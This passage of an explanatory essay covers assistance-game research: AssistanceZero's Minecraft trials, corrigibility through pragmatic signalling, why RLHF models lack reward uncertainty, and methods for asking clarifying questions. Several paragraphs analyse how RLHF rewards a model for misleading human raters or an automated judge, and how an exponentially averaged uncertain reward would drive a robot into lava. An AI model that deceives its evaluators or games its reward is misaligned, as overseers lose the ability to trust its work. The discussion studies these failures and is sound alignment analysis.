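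Two of the models assumed that H acts almost optimally, and one of those approximated the noisily rational H of the Berkeley papers. Both predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast. After three minutes they had finished about 80% of a house, while people had finished 25%. Models that simply imitated the recordings predicted individual actions much better but built too slowly, perhaps because small errors accumulated. The best of them had finished 9% after three minutes and 71% after twenty, by which time people had finished 95%.

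The most useful models combined the two approaches, using tree search to look for rewarding actions but starting from the imitation model's predictions of what a person would do. The one that Laidlaw and colleagues chose had finished 26% of the task after three minutes and 91% after twenty.

They then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with near-optimal humans performed worst. The theorems of 2016 and 2017 relied on a noisily rational H, but training with that model worked poorly in this game.

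### Comparison with other assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants by methods similar to those behind current AI products. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict H's next action and acted when it was confident, much as a coding tool completes a line of code. They made the other by training the same network further to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, an early stage in training a chatbot.

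Neither assistant helped much. The simulated human placed or broke 245 blocks when building alone, 240 with the first assistant and 241 with the second. With AssistanceZero she placed or broke 179, and R built 26% of the house. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as the researchers liked.

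Sixteen people in a study then each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone.

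Participants were impressed by how R responded to corrections. In one example, R built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, R broke the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. R had learned to treat people's actions, including undoing its work, as evidence about θ.

This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a helpful assistant, and it comes from tests with real users, which the reviewers had wanted. It provides little evidence about shutdown, because the game has no off switch and R never has to choose between carrying on and letting H stop it. Mistakes are also easy to undo, since either player can remove a misplaced block. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so R's prior was roughly right. Carey and Neth doubted that this condition would hold for a more powerful system. The study did test one kind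 of misspecification, since R trained with a simulated human and then worked with real ones.

### When a correction has no effect

Even without an off switch, H needs to be able to change R's course, and an R that uses ordinary IRL can make this impossible for a time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a four-block structure. Two blocks are already stacked, H adds the third, and R adds the last.

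If H wants an L, she can usefully put her block on top or at the side. If she wants a second shape, only the side will do. An IRL robot, R, assumes that an H who wants the L would choose the side half the time. If R's initial belief in the second shape is 25%, seeing her choose the side raises it only to 40%, so R completes the L. R also completes the L if she puts her block on top. H therefore can't get the second shape, however rational R assumes she is. The same is true whenever R's initial belief in that shape is below one third.

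They solve this with the pragmatic reasoning of Fisac and colleagues. An H who wants the L signals it by putting her block on top, so a block at the side indicates that she wants the second shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where every goal can have a distinctive action, one round of this reasoning reaches an optimal solution with little computation.

They call the resulting robot corrigible because H can steer it to any goal, regardless of its initial beliefs. This is narrower than Soares and colleagues' definition, which also covers shutdown and deception. Steering the robot also depends on H's cooperation. A person who wants the L but isn't thinking about signalling may put her block at the side, and a pragmatic R could then build the wrong shape.

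*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that H and R play repeatedly. The paper measures how far H and R fall short of the best joint policies they could have chosen in hindsight.

### How training on human feedback differs

Developers of language models mostly use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same request, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score. The language model then trains to maximise

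E[r(x, y)] − λD,

where r(x, y) is the score for answer y to request x, D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that in standard RLHF, r is a single number with no indication of how sure the reward model is. A CIRL robot acts on its belief about θ. A language model trained with RLHF may well pick up what a user wants during a conversation, but it has no explicit prior over θ and nobody built it to act on one. The off-switch theorem therefore gives no reason to expect it to defer.

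RLHF also gives the model less reason to ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues note that people usually compare conversations that differ only in the last message, so a model does well by giving an answer they like immediately. It can also do well by misleading them. In an assistance game, R's reward depends on θ, not on H's opinion of its work, so R gains nothing from fooling her.

They didn't test this claim against RLHF itself, which would have been hard to apply in Minecraft. More than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and it is unclear how a person would judge whether a step left was better than a step up.

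They do sketch how an assistance game could train a language model. Each message would be an action, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a person who wants the task done, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had done it. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the code has to pass, with some hidden from the simulated person. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the simulated person wouldn't notice.

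In the first version of this proposal, however, the judge's verdict replaces H's true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues expect less deception because the judge knows the task and is as capable as the assistant. But the verdict is still a proxy, and an assistant that misled the judge would be rewarded for it.

Training in an assistance game also doesn't guarantee that a model will reason as a CIRL robot does. Shah drew a similar distinction on TalkRL between how people train a system and what the system then does. Human feedback could in principle produce a system that behaves like an assistive robot. Conversely, AssistanceZero played just as well when the researchers turned off the search and let it follow the network's recommended actions, without using its explicit predictions of θ. Any uncertainty that affected its choices was then inside the network, where it would be hard to check.

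### Reward models that are unsure

Some researchers have tried to add the missing uncertainty to the reward model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that infers a distribution over rewards from a few examples. It builds on earlier Bayesian reward models used to limit reward hacking.

How the system uses the uncertainty matters as much as whether it has any. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* examines which single number should replace r when the reward is uncertain. One approach treats choosing an answer as probabilistic inference and averages e^(r/λ) over the possible rewards. Because the exponential gives high values so much weight, uncertainty raises an answer's effective reward.

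The lava example from inverse reward design shows the danger of this. If a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, the exponential average with λ = 1 values it at about 8.9. A robot that used this value would seek out the lava because the lava's worth was uncertain.

A cautious reward model can stop training from favouring doubtful answers, but the trained assistant can't necessarily identify which of a user's wishes it is uncertain about.

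### Asking before acting

Clarifying questions are the most direct sign that an assistant recognises its own uncertainty. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) tested three models that process images and text. The models had to work out which object a speaker meant and were told to ask for clarification if unsure. Even in this simple task, they often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to turn it into a suitable question.

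One response is to train models to ask about what a request leaves out. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the researchers remove some details from a complete request. The assistant questions a simulated user, whose patience varies, and then answers the request. Its reward is the share of the missing details that a judge finds it got right. As in an assistance game, the assistant is rewarded for meeting a goal that it can't see at first.

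*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) stays much closer to the original model. It defines a conversational assistance game in which θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. Its method, REVOIR, needs no extra training. REVOIR prompts a language model to list several possible intents and score how well each fits the conversation, then treats the scores as an approximate belief over θ. It simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much better the assistant could act after hearing them, and asks a question only if the improvement is worth the user's time.

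Suppose a user asks for an email and the assistant thinks she is equally likely to want a formal or a casual tone. The right tone is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1 point. If the assistant has only one attempt, writing immediately is worth 5 points on average and asking first is worth 9, so it asks. If she can correct a wrong draft and lose only 1 point, writing immediately is worth 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 9.5, so it writes. It would ask first if a correction subtracted more than 2 points.

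Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions and on planning household tasks. In the household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could correct an answer afterwards, it often rated a question as not worth asking. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and generally asked less as their reasoning effort increased.

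Another language model simulated these users, although the researchers made sure that REVOIR's own model of the user differed from the simulation. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and its belief covers only the intents that its language model generates. If the right intent is not among them, weighing the others more carefully won't help, just as R in the first section could never learn that H wanted plain hot water.

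An assistant can also work without inferring a goal at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program, such as boilerplate, and to leave the important design decisions to the person. The assistant adds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, then stops. Because this method has no θ, nobody has to supply a prior over θ. But people also make predictable mistakes, and the assistant could complete those too.
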